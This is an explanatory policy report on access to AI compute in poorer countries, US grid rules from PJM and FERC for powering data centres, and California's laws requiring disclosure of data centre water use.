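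UN members have since done more to discuss AI than to share computing power. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for options for voluntary funding. In August 2025 they created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which supplies chips. Guterres was still calling for the fund in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy a billion GPU-hours, enough to run about 114,000 chips for a year, with nothing left for training or data. Anthropic spent nearly three times the fund's target on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

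Guterres made that call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary, so it gives researchers in poorer countries no right to computing time. India made a firmer promise about its own supply, with its technology minister announcing 20,000 GPUs on top of the existing 38,000, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). By June the total had risen by about 7,000.

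In Africa, too, the largest sum exists only in a declaration. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a $60 billion fund for AI that would combine public, private and charitable money. Cassava Technologies, a private company that runs data centres and networks across the continent, has more definite plans. It announced in 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. This is a commercial investment, so researchers will benefit only if they or someone else can pay for computing time.

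Advocates of such projects often say that only 5% of Africa's AI practitioners have the computing power they need. The claim appears to come from a 2024 UN Development Programme article that drew on Zindi, an online community where data scientists compete to solve problems. People choose to join Zindi, so its members may differ from other AI practitioners in Africa, many of whom work in universities or large companies. How much computing power is enough also depends on what a person is trying to do. The figure therefore does not reliably measure how many people across the continent lack computing power. It is still reasonable evidence of a widespread shortage, and it fits the Oxford census, which found AI chips in the public cloud of only one African country.

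### Owning chips, renting them or using existing models

A government with limited money can buy chips, pay for guaranteed time on someone else's, or help people use existing models. Owning chips gives it the most control, because it can decide who gets priority, keep sensitive data in the country and continue working if a foreign cloud company closes its account.

Whether owning is also cheaper depends mainly on how busy the chips are. An H100 costs about $30,000, and if it lasts five years, the purchase price per hour of use is:

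$30,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × share of time in use)

A chip in constant use costs $0.68 per hour of use, but at 22% use, the rate in India, the cost rises to $3.11. That is more than the commercial rent the Indian minister quoted, even without counting electricity, a building and staff. At 60% use, the cost is $1.14. A country should therefore be fairly sure of its demand before it buys a large fleet, and could start with a small cluster that researchers will keep busy.

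Renting abroad avoids this risk, but *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, warns that foreign rentals depend on decisions in Washington. The American rules of November 2026 restrict rented computing for Chinese companies, and officials could extend such limits to other customers. A long contract would protect the buyer against higher prices, but the cloud company would still have to obey its own government. Countries could reduce the danger by renting from companies in more than one country, though most large cloud companies are American.

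In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects to spending so much on computing. He argues that competition makes computing cheaper without any subsidy, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. He is right that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. But the price of a GPU-hour has risen recently, so a researcher who needs a fixed number of hours cannot count on paying less by waiting.

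The Indian Express article also proposes that India adapt existing free models to its own law, medicine, farming and languages. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the best free models are only about four months behind the leading paid ones. Adapting a model takes far less computing than building one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2.8 million GPU-hours for its V3 model, and less than 0.2% of that went on the later stage that made it useful for particular tasks. A country that takes this approach depends on foreign developers to keep publishing their models, but they can't take back the ones it has already downloaded.

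Power supply limits national fleets much more than small clusters. A hundred H100s need about 200 kW, including cooling, which a university with a reliable grid connection could probably supply. The IndiaAI Mission's 45,000 GPUs would need about 90 MW if they were all H100s. Sachdeva's *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption* reports that India had roughly 1,500 MW of data centre capacity in 2025 and may have 6,500 MW by 2030. A national shortage of power is therefore unlikely to explain the Mission's idle chips, but a fleet of the same size would seriously strain the grid of a small country with frequent power cuts.

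Whichever option a country chooses, it will struggle without skilled staff. Outlook Business' *Compute for the Global South* notes that once GPUs are available, teams must still set up software, bring data together, and get models to run reliably. India plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 master's students and 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in AI, but many will need several years before they can lead a large project.

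Safety researchers in poorer countries would probably make the best use of a small budget by combining open-weight models with a modest amount of guaranteed computing. For example, a group could test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Marathi or Swahili, then try to correct the model. If this took as many GPU-hours as the final stage of training DeepSeek's V3, the computing would cost about $6,000 at India's subsidised price. The group would probably spend more on the doctors and native speakers who write the questions and judge the answers.

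## How the largest US grid decides which data centres get power

Electricity is also running short in the United States, the country with the most AI chips. The operator of the grid that serves much of the eastern US has failed twice in a row to buy as much generating capacity as it needs, largely because of data centres. The operator, its federal regulator and the state governments are still arguing about which data centres should get power, who should lose it first in an emergency, and who should pay.

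### Why electricity limits compute

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3%. Both figures include data centres that do no AI work. The United States accounted for about 45% of the 2024 demand.

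Even at three per cent of the world's electricity, demand from data centres can cause shortages, because they cluster in a few places and companies can build them much faster than the grid can grow. The IEA estimated that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in a rich country, and that about a fifth of planned data centre projects could face delays. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his main problem had shifted from getting chips to finding powered buildings to put them in.

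### PJM, FERC and the capacity auction

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It owns neither the power stations nor the lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve its tariff, the document that sets its prices and rules. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Most data centres buy their power from a local utility, so federal and state rules both affect them.

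A new data centre needs a grid connection with enough room on the lines, and the grid needs enough power stations to supply everyone when demand is highest (resource adequacy). The data centre's developer applies to the local utility for a connection, and the utility works out what upgrades the lines need. Anyone building a power station joins a separate queue at PJM. Both processes have been slow.

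PJM secures these power stations through a capacity auction. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and takes bids from owners who promise to have their plants ready in a given year. Customers who promise to cut their use can bid too. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the winning bids and pass the cost on to their customers.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year and $333.44 for 2027/28, according to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat). Even so, the 2027/28 auction fell 6,623 MW short, according to *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026). The next auction, in July 2026, reached its price cap of $325 and still fell 6,831 MW short, about 4% of the requirement, leaving PJM with a 14.4% reserve, below its 20% target.

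A shortfall makes blackouts more likely but not certain. PJM faced this risk in October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with maintenance at power stations. The US Department of Energy issued an emergency order that let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*.

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 GW of that growth, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). That is about a fifth of all the capacity PJM bought in its latest auction. Such forecasts are uncertain, partly because a developer may apply to several utilities but plan to build only one data centre. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than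 it had forecast a year earlier.

PJM has no clear power to turn data centres away. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads (very large single users of electricity) that it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the request in March 2026 and said it was dealing with the issues in other cases, as RTO Insider reported.

### Less than full service

FERC's first major decision, in December 2025, concerned data centres built beside power stations. Developers liked this arrangement because they expected it to get them power sooner. PJM's tariff did not clearly cover it, and FERC found that similar projects had been treated differently, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

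Ordinary network service is firm, meaning that PJM plans enough lines and power stations to meet the customer's full demand at all times. FERC told PJM to add three alternatives:

- Interim service is non-firm. The data centre takes power when the grid can spare it, until the upgrades for full service are finished.
- Firm contract demand guarantees a fixed number of megawatts and no more.
- Non-firm contract demand gives the customer grid power that PJM may interrupt, with no promise of full service later.

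Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) illustrates firm contract demand with a 1,000 MW data centre beside a 900 MW power station. The data centre could choose to buy only 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan lines and capacity for only that amount. If the power station failed, the data centre would have to cut its use instead of drawing the missing 900 MW from the grid.

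These services also set an order of priority. In June 2026 FERC agreed that PJM could cut power to interim customers when capacity ran short, because these customers "do not pay generation capacity charges" (PJM, 2026). Customers who had paid for capacity could keep using it.

On the same day, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to defend their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. It suggested counting any new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW as a large load. It also asked for services suited to flexible users, including those not located beside a power station. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

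### What giving up 100 hours is worth

A 500 MW data centre might draw power steadily all year except for the 100 hours when the grid's supply is tightest, when it has agreed to shut down completely.

- Energy given up: 500 MW × 100 hours = 50,000 MWh
- Energy in a full year: 500 MW × 8,760 hours = 4,380,000 MWh
- Share given up: 50,000 ÷ 4,380,000 ≈ 1.1%

The loss is smaller if the cuts last fewer hours or are only partial, but it can be larger if the load is uneven. For example, a data centre that averages 70% of its maximum load but would be running at its maximum in all 100 hours would lose 1.6%.

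The grid gains much more than 1.1%, because PJM has to plan for the worst hours of the year. If the data centre reliably switches off in those hours, nobody needs to pay for power stations to supply it then. At the latest auction price, 500 MW of capacity costs:

500 × $325 × 365 ≈ $59 million a year

Suppliers have to pay for a reserve on top of this. If the local lines are most strained in the same hours, the utility may be able to postpone upgrades too.

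That saving alone would hardly persuade the owner. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the site could run about 287,000 H100s. Stopping them for 100 hours would lose 29 million GPU-hours, worth about $57 million at $2 each. That is almost exactly what the capacity would have cost. The deal is better for the owner if backup generators can keep some of the chips running, though generators burn fuel and pollute the air nearby.

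Connecting earlier gains a data centre far more computing than the cuts take away. If accepting cuts lets it open a year sooner, it gains 8,660 hours of computing in that year, enough to make up for 87 years of cuts. Opening just a month sooner makes up for seven years of cuts. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a customer who wants full service from the start generally has to wait until all the necessary upgrades are complete.

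The approach requires larger cuts as more data centres use it. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing US power stations could supply 76 GW of new load if that load were cut by 0.25% of its annual electricity use, and 126 GW if it were cut by 1%. The study did not model whether transmission lines could carry the power. The hours when power is scarce also come in clusters. A developer can save a training run's progress and pause it for a day during a cold spell, but a company running models for customers needs spare chips in another region.

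### The curtailment plan that FERC rejected

To address the shortage, PJM proposed in August 2026 that utilities provide enough new generating capacity to match the combined peak demand of their new large loads. New loads without matching capacity could still connect under an Interim Resource Adequacy Service, but would lose power before other customers in an emergency.

PJM would have given orders to utilities, not to data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, each utility area would have had to cut demand in proportion to its share of the new large load that lacked new supply. States could then have used a register of large loads to identify the customers affected. Data centres could have switched to backup generators, and might have received a credit for their help.

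The plan was also meant to protect other customers from high prices. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would have excluded new large loads that lacked their own supply from the calculation of how much capacity to buy, beginning with the 2029/30 auction, so they would no longer have pushed up the auction price for everyone else.

On 9 October FERC accepted the register and rejected the rest. According to T&D World, it gave two main reasons. First, most large loads are retail customers, so PJM would have intruded on the states' authority by placing duties on these customers, deciding which of them would lose power and, in effect, setting a retail rate for their compensation. Second, the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads.

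In June, FERC let PJM cut interim customers first, but those customers choose a service that costs less because it is less reliable. The rejected plan, by contrast, would have given new data centres lower priority because they were large and new and lacked matching generation, even if they had bought ordinary service from their utility.

FERC did not rule out cutting power to data centres before homes. One commissioner, David Rosner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that he wants state regulators to write the rules. He also thinks operators should use such cuts only after exhausting voluntary ones. PJM had instead planned to cut power to the new data centres before calling on customers it pays to use less.

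PJM now knows where the largest users are but cannot single them out in an emergency. The register records each site's size, location, power supply, schedule and backup generation, but not what the site computes.

### The November filings

All six grid operators proposed new rules in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them.

| Operator | Region | A main feature of the proposal |
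|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | Studies power stations and large loads together in a 12-month cycle |
| SPP | Central states | Non-firm service for up to seven years while customers wait for upgrades |
| MISO | Midwest and part of the South | Standard contracts for recovering upgrade costs, and a public dashboard |
| NYISO | New York | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal services |
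| CAISO | Most of California | Local utilities keep the lead, with an interim flexible connection |
| ISO-NE | New England | Customers who want firm service must bring new power supply |

PJM's joint study could save time because a power station and a data centre close together may need fewer new lines than either would alone. PJM would also offer the three new services, whose customers must show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an order. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. A 500 MW data centre would lose far more computing in a 120-day suspension than in the 100 hours in the example above, so its owner would have good reason to obey.

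SPP also proposes a service for users who can stop drawing power very often. It would cut their power to zero whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour, an ordinary wholesale price even when there is no emergency. That might suit computing jobs with no deadline, but few owners would want to leave expensive chips idle so often.

FERC has yet to rule on these proposals. PJM wants several of its changes to take effect on 16 March 2027.

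### Who pays

Monthly household bills in New Jersey rose by $22.67 to $28.02 in June 2025, and the state's utility regulator called PJM's capacity prices the main driver, according to The Energy News Beat. The effect varies widely by place. In Maryland, the state's consumer advocate expected customers of one utility to pay $2.50 more a month in 2026/27 and customers of another to pay $3.36 less after credits. In Pennsylvania, the average household bill rose from $106.03 in 2020 to $166.73 in 2025, but those totals include fuel, local wires and all other charges as well as capacity.

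None of these figures separates out the effect of data centres. PJM's market monitor tried to estimate it by recalculating the auctions for 2025/26 to 2027/28 without data centre demand. It attributed about $23 billion of the $47 billion total cost to data centres, including some that did not yet exist. Their share was about 63% in the first of these auctions, which led to New Jersey's increases. Applying that share to New Jersey's figures would give roughly $14 to $18 a month per household. This is a rough guide, because capacity prices were the main cause of the increases but not the only one.

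The monitor's method is reasonable, but it assigns all the blame for a shortage to one group of users. Because supply was tight, removing any other block of demand of the same size would also have lowered the price. Slow connections for new power stations, plant closures and stricter estimates of existing plants' reliability also tightened supply. Data centre companies can also argue that large users help pay for existing lines and power stations, which can lower everyone else's bills. That is true where a grid has spare capacity, but PJM has too little.

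PJM's attempt to buy the missing capacity has led to a similar dispute. It planned a one-off purchase of up to 6,831 MW from new sources, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. At that price the full amount would cost:

6,831 × $555 × 365 ≈ $1.38 billion a year

Split evenly among the 67 million people in the region, this comes to about $21 each. FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, mainly over who would pay. PJM wanted to divide the cost among utility areas according to their growth in demand. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* explains FERC's worry that this measure could miss new data centres already included in PJM's basic forecast. Households in areas with little growth might then pay for data centres elsewhere.

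The Department of Energy sided with FERC in a rare public filing. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the department's view that large loads must fund the generation they require. The department based this view on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by companies to protect other customers from such costs. PJM said it would file a revised plan by 29 October.

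Even if costs were divided fairly between areas, each state would still have to decide how to split its share among customers, because PJM cannot charge individual data centres for retail costs. If a state does nothing, households and data centres in the same area may pay at the same rate.

Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Under SPP's November proposal for dividing such costs, all customers in the region would pay for upgrades up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the new user would pay the rest. A 500 MW data centre that needed $100 million of upgrades would reach the $25 million limit and owe the remaining $75 million.

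On-site power stations complicate the division further. A data centre that generates its own power may draw little from the grid most of the time but still rely on it when its generator fails. To make large users pay for this backup, PJM wants to let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exceptions.

### May a grid rank users by what they compute?

Federal law forbids grid operators to discriminate unduly or give anyone an undue preference, but they may treat customers differently for a good reason. FERC accepts reasons connected with electricity, such as which service a customer bought, how much that customer costs to supply, and whether it can switch off quickly. For example, PJM may interrupt a customer that bought interruptible power.

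PJM would therefore find it hard to give a data centre priority because it runs safety research, or to put one last because it generates advertisements. A megawatt has the same effect on the grid in both cases. None of FERC's decisions about PJM in 2025 and 2026 depended on AI safety.

State regulators have more freedom. Utilities already try to spare hospitals when they have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, and Rosner's remark about critical functions suggests that states could draw similar distinctions between data centres. But one building may hold hospital records, a chatbot and a safety experiment, in a mix that changes from hour to hour, and the utility's meter measures only the total power. If safety work got priority, companies would have a strong reason to label other work as safety research, which even AI companies find hard to define.

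Public research supercomputers may not need special treatment. One the size of Britain's Isambard-AI would draw less than 10 MW, far below the 50 MW at which FERC and PJM count a user as a large load. A researcher who rents chips in a large commercial data centre is more exposed to the rules for large loads.

Priority for safety work would be easier to arrange inside the data centre, where the owner knows which jobs are safety research. PJM's new services would allow this, since a customer beside a power station can combine firm and non-firm power. The owner of a 500 MW site could buy 25 MW of firm service, enough for about 14,000 H100s, and reserve those chips for safety research. At the latest auction price, the 25 MW of capacity would cost about $3 million a year. A funder or government that pays for safety research could require this firm supply in its contract, and FERC would not have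 to judge the value of each customer's computing.

### Texas and Ireland

Texas has already passed a law much like the plan FERC rejected. Under Senate Bill 6 of 2025, users of at least 75 MW that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off before or during rolling blackouts. The grid operator may also tell them to switch to backup generators in an emergency. The law exempts some critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities, so it ranks users by function, though not by what they compute. Developers must also disclose whether they have applied for power elsewhere in the state for the same project, which should make forecasts more reliable.

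Texas could do this in one law because most of the state is on its own grid, which lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The states in PJM would each have to pass their own rules, and a developer might build its data centre in the state with the weakest ones.

Ireland restricts connections more directly. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had for years accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced that approach with conditions for new data centres nationwide. Each must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its demand. After a transition of up to six years, it must also meet at least 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

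The Irish rules protect the grid in an emergency better than a promise to pay higher charges would, because the new capacity has to exist. They also make data centres more expensive and may lead some companies to build elsewhere. ISO-NE's proposal for New England would similarly require new supply for firm service, but users without it could still get non-firm service.

### Electricity as a brake on AI

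People who think AI is developing too fast may see some benefit in the shortage. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build and are impossible to hide, so a limited supply slows the growth of computing without a treaty or inspections. It could also give safety work more time, which was one aim of the Diffusion Rule's quotas.

As a safety policy, though, a power shortage has serious weaknesses. It limits electricity rather than computing, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Research also continues on the chips that are already running. The shortage delays medical research and safety experiments along with more dangerous work.

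High capacity prices are unlikely to stop the largest companies from building data centres. The 287,000 H100s in a 500 MW data centre would cost about $8.6 billion at $30,000 each. Even at PJM's proposed limit of $555 per megawatt-day, a year's capacity would add about $101 million, or 1.2% of the price of the chips. Companies that can't get a grid connection can build their own generators. xAI ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis, and local residents objected to the pollution.

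A small university cluster can usually run on the campus supply, so its owner may never join a queue for a grid connection. But researchers who rent chips will probably pay more if scarce power keeps new data centres from opening. So will smaller AI developers, which can't easily afford their own power stations. A power shortage could therefore slow the whole industry while giving the richest companies a larger share of the available computing power.

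## Water disclosure in California and local votes on data centres

A data centre that has secured its electricity may still need water for cooling, and in the United States local utilities and governments usually decide whether it gets any. They have often had to decide without knowing how much water the site would use. California passed two laws in September 2026 to give them that information. Six weeks later, voters in 10 states considered local measures to restrict data centres and approved them almost everywhere.

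### How much water data centres use

US data centres consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year on site, according to the Water Foundation (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres). The lower figure comes from Shehabi, Smith and colleagues' *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote at Congress's request. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the laboratory's estimate for 2023 as 17.4 billion gallons.

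Company disclosures offer a rough check. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures from five hyperscale operators, with about 86% of that group's computing load, and from seven companies that rent out data centre space, with about 22% of theirs. If the rest of each group used water at the same rate, the total would be:

(31.5 ÷ 0.86) + (9.6 ÷ 0.22) ≈ 80 billion litres, or 21 billion gallons

That total is close to the laboratory's estimate, given a year's growth between the two. But more than half of it depends on the seven rental companies being typical.

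Power stations consume much more water to supply data centres than the data centres consume themselves. Shehabi and colleagues multiplied the electricity that data centres used in 2023 by the average water consumed to generate it in the regions where they are located:

176 billion kWh × 4.52 litres ≈ 796 billion litres, or about 210 billion gallons

The usual figure of 211 billion gallons is this estimate before rounding. It is twelve times the on-site figure but less reliable. The calculation assumes that every data centre uses the ordinary regional mix of electricity, and leaves out on-site generators and contracts for wind or solar power, which need little water. The result also depends on how researchers treat hydropower. Masanet shows that the estimate for American hydropower can be 84 litres per kWh if all the evaporation from a reservoir is attributed to electricity, or 4.3 if only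 a share of the evaporation added by the dam is. An average of 4.52 litres per kWh is near the top of the published range for all other kinds of power station, so reservoirs probably account for much of it.

The most quoted forecast, 60 to 110 billion gallons of on-site consumption in 2030, comes from Han and colleagues. It assumes that data centres will keep using as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024. If that amount fell by 10% a year, consumption would be about half as high. This lower forecast seems more likely if new sites can use the warm coolant that lets dry coolers work in most climates.

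Water use at power stations will depend on how the country generates its electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update of the laboratory's report, projects that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. At the 2023 average for water consumed per kilowatt-hour, generating 649 TWh would consume about 775 billion gallons, but new solar and wind farms would lower that average.

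All these totals depend on method. Masanet reviewed 31 studies, nine-tenths of them published since 2023, and found that the choice of method could change an estimate for the United States roughly 24-fold.

### Small totals and high peaks

PPIC's *Will Data Centers Threaten California's Water?* reports that some people consider data centres' water use a drop in the bucket, and nationally they are right. Data centres' on-site use and the generation of their power together account for less than 1% of US water consumption, according to ITIF, while irrigation accounts for about 43% of water withdrawals in the contiguous states. Google's data centres in Nebraska consumed about 732 million gallons in 2025, according to the environmental news site Grist. That would cover about 2,250 acres a foot deep, and Nebraska irrigates roughly 8 million acres.

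But a town's water system has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year. A utility's other customers together typically use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on the peak day. Han and colleagues put the ratio at 3 to 10, and sometimes higher, for data centres with evaporative cooling. They describe a planned site in Wisconsin that would use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, as much as 170 American homes use indoors. The peak-day request was for 700,000 gallons, as much as 5,100 homes use indoors, because the site needs water for cooling only in hot weather.

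Many water systems have little spare capacity. In a federal survey from 2006, the latest of its kind, the average system could treat 0.72 million gallons a day more than its customers used at peak demand. A 100 MW data centre with evaporative cooling may need 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". The county expected its water rates to rise by 33% over two years to pay for expansion, unless it found outside funding.

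Reserved water capacity overstates what data centres use, because operators ask for extra in case of extreme heat or growth. Han and colleagues cite an estimated ratio of peak to average use of 3.5 to 3.7 across Northern Virginia, which has many sites with different cooling systems. However, utility data for one service area there show a ratio of 10 in 2024. Even the lower figure is well above the ratio for other customers.

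Farms use far more water nationally than data centres do, but that doesn't help a town whose treatment plant is full. A company could pay farmers in the same basin to use less, which might protect a shrinking aquifer, but the town would still need a bigger plant. Money is a lesser obstacle for the industry. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that data centres will need by 2030 at around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion with fast growth, compared with about $700 billion of US spending on data centres in 2026 alone. Time is a bigger obstacle, since finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

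### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar disclosure bill in 2025. He said he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements" without understanding their full effect on businesses and their customers. Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply* reports that early proposals that year included statewide limits on consumption, but lawmakers dropped the limits before the veto. E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use* reports that New Jersey's governor also vetoed a reporting bill.

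Public opposition to data centres then grew, and on 21 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills by the same Assembly member, Diane Papan. Supporters had told the California Legislature that local officials often lacked the information they needed to decide on a project. GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) and GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026) reproduce the final texts. From January 2027, a company that wants to build and run a data centre must do the following:

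1. It gives its water supplier an estimate of its water use in an average year, in the highest month and on the highest day, and names the expected source.
2. It repeats these figures when it applies to the city or county for a business licence. It makes both statements under penalty of perjury.
3. Before the city or county may approve construction, the company provides a water supply assessment, its projected water use, its efficiency measures, and details of the jobs and wages it expects to offer.
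4. It takes on the full cost of any pipes, treatment works or storage that the project needs. The water supplier decides what is necessary.
5. From January 2028, it also submits a water scarcity plan before approval.
6. Whenever it renews its business licence, it reports how much water it used in the previous calendar year, from which sources, and what type of cooling system it has.

The rules in steps 3 to 5 also apply to an expansion that raises a site's peak water use. Such an expansion could include new cooling equipment in an existing building (Mondaq, 2026).

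The water supply assessment is the most demanding document. The company must show that the supply can meet the needs of the data centre and of all existing and planned users, and must identify the water rights involved. Until now, California generally required such assessments only for large projects under its environmental review law, such as developments of more than 500 homes. The new law sets no minimum size for a data centre, so a private university building a small one might need an assessment.

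A 100 MW data centre with cooling towers, like the one in the earlier worked example, would evaporate about 230 million gallons of water a year. If it evaporates 75% of the water it withdraws, it would withdraw about 850,000 gallons on an average day. Han and colleagues estimate that peak daily use for cooling towers is at least 2.2 times the average, so the company would have to declare a peak of about 1.9 million gallons a day. The supplier could then compare that figure with its spare capacity before construction starts.

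The scarcity plan must cover five levels of dryness, from an abnormally dry year to an exceptional drought. Its measures include reducing withdrawals in stages, recycling water, producing less heat and, where necessary, temporarily shutting down some of the load. A data centre could have to stop some of its computing in a severe drought, and to avoid that its owner might prefer to switch to dry cooling and pay for the extra electricity. The law doesn't specify how large the cuts must be or what happens to a company that ignores its plan, though a city could make the plan a condition of its permit.

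The rule on infrastructure costs protects other customers from bills like those in Newton County, but it will rarely deter a large company. Han and colleagues cite a planned data centre in Virginia that needs about $300 million of water infrastructure, which its operator will probably pay for. That is only 3.5% of the cost of chips for a 500 MW site. Lawmakers may have expected a legal challenge, because they made this rule severable, meaning that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes the rule down.

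### What the laws leave out

The yearly reports have a serious gap. They give only a company's total water use for the year, although the company must predict its peak daily use before it opens. The water supplier can check that prediction against its meters, but residents who read the licence filings cannot. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Colorado bill that would have required operators to report their actual peak daily demand each year.

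Lawmakers also removed several provisions before the final vote. CalMatters' tracking page *AB 2469* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have barred most new data centres from areas with critically overdrawn groundwater. This was the only provision in either bill that directly restricted where data centres may take water. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version of AB 2619 that also required operators to report indirect water use. The final text still requires them to report "total" and "direct" water use but defines only "direct". Companies may therefore disagree about whether the total includes water used in power generation, which would multiply the average data centre's figure by about thirteen.

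An earlier version of the same bill would have made state agencies write guidelines on efficient water use by 2029. The final text omits that deadline, though National Law Review still lists it as part of the law. The guidelines would have cost the state $2 million in the first year and $1 million a year after that, according to the news organisation CalMatters.

Michael Kiparsky, who directs the Wheeler Water Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, called the bills "necessary, but not sufficient". He expects small communities to struggle to interpret the new data, and wants the state to send them a team of experts and publish all the reports in one place. After Newsom signed the bills, Kiparsky (2026) called them great progress in *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use*, but asked for further improvements. A central website would help a lot in practice. The licence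 filings will be public records, but California has more than 500 cities and counties, and anyone who wants to know how much water data centres take from one river basin may have to ask dozens of them.

Industry groups object that the laws single out data centres. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told CalMatters that other large commercial and industrial users should also have to report, which would put the figures in context. That is reasonable for planning, since a utility needs to know about every large customer. But data centres differ from most of those customers in how much water they evaporate and how sharply their demand rises in hot weather. Business groups also warned that the wider package of seven data centre bills could discourage development in the state (Miller 2026, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*). The water rules alone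 seem unlikely to do that, because they mostly require studies that a careful developer would want anyway.

Associations of California's cities and counties opposed AB 2469 for a different reason, saying it weakened local governments' ability to represent their communities through their own permit systems. The law does stop a city from approving a data centre without the required documents, even if the city already has all the information it wants. But the city can still refuse a project that meets every requirement.

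### Disclosure compared with limits on use

California requires companies to tell officials how much water they will use, but sets no limit. Bills in Michigan and Illinois would require large users to get permits. The table is based on the National Law Review's account of the three states.

| | California | Michigan (SB 1046) | Illinois (POWER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law from January 2027 | Proposed in June 2026 | Failed to pass in spring 2026 |
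| Public information | Company filings with cities and counties | Yearly state reports for each water supply area | Quarterly reports on projected use |
| Water permit | None | For new consumptive withdrawals above 550,000 gallons a day | For each site, after a public hearing, renewable every five years |
| Limit on use | None | 2 million gallons a day of consumption | No general cap, but a plan for cuts in a shortage |

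The effect of Michigan's cap would depend on how officials count a day's use. The Indiana data centre with an allocation of 8 million gallons a day would evaporate about 6 million on its peak day, three times the cap. Han and colleagues estimate that its average use is less than a sixth of its peak, or under 1 million gallons a day, so it would comply easily if regulators applied the cap to a yearly average. Applied that way, the cap would do little to protect a town's supply in a heatwave.

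A fixed cap also sets the same limit everywhere. Two million gallons a day is little for Lake Michigan but could be far too much for an inland aquifer. The Illinois bill would let officials judge each site and hear from residents, and a five-year permit would let them respond if the climate or the local population changed. This approach takes more staff time, and companies may hesitate to spend billions on a building whose permit could lapse. Governor Pritzker indicated that lawmakers might return to data centre legislation in their November session.

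Disclosure is useful even without a cap, because officials can't set a sensible limit until they know how much is being used. Nebraska doesn't have an official count of its data centres. It recently passed a law requiring them to report their yearly water use and power demand to the state, according to Grist.

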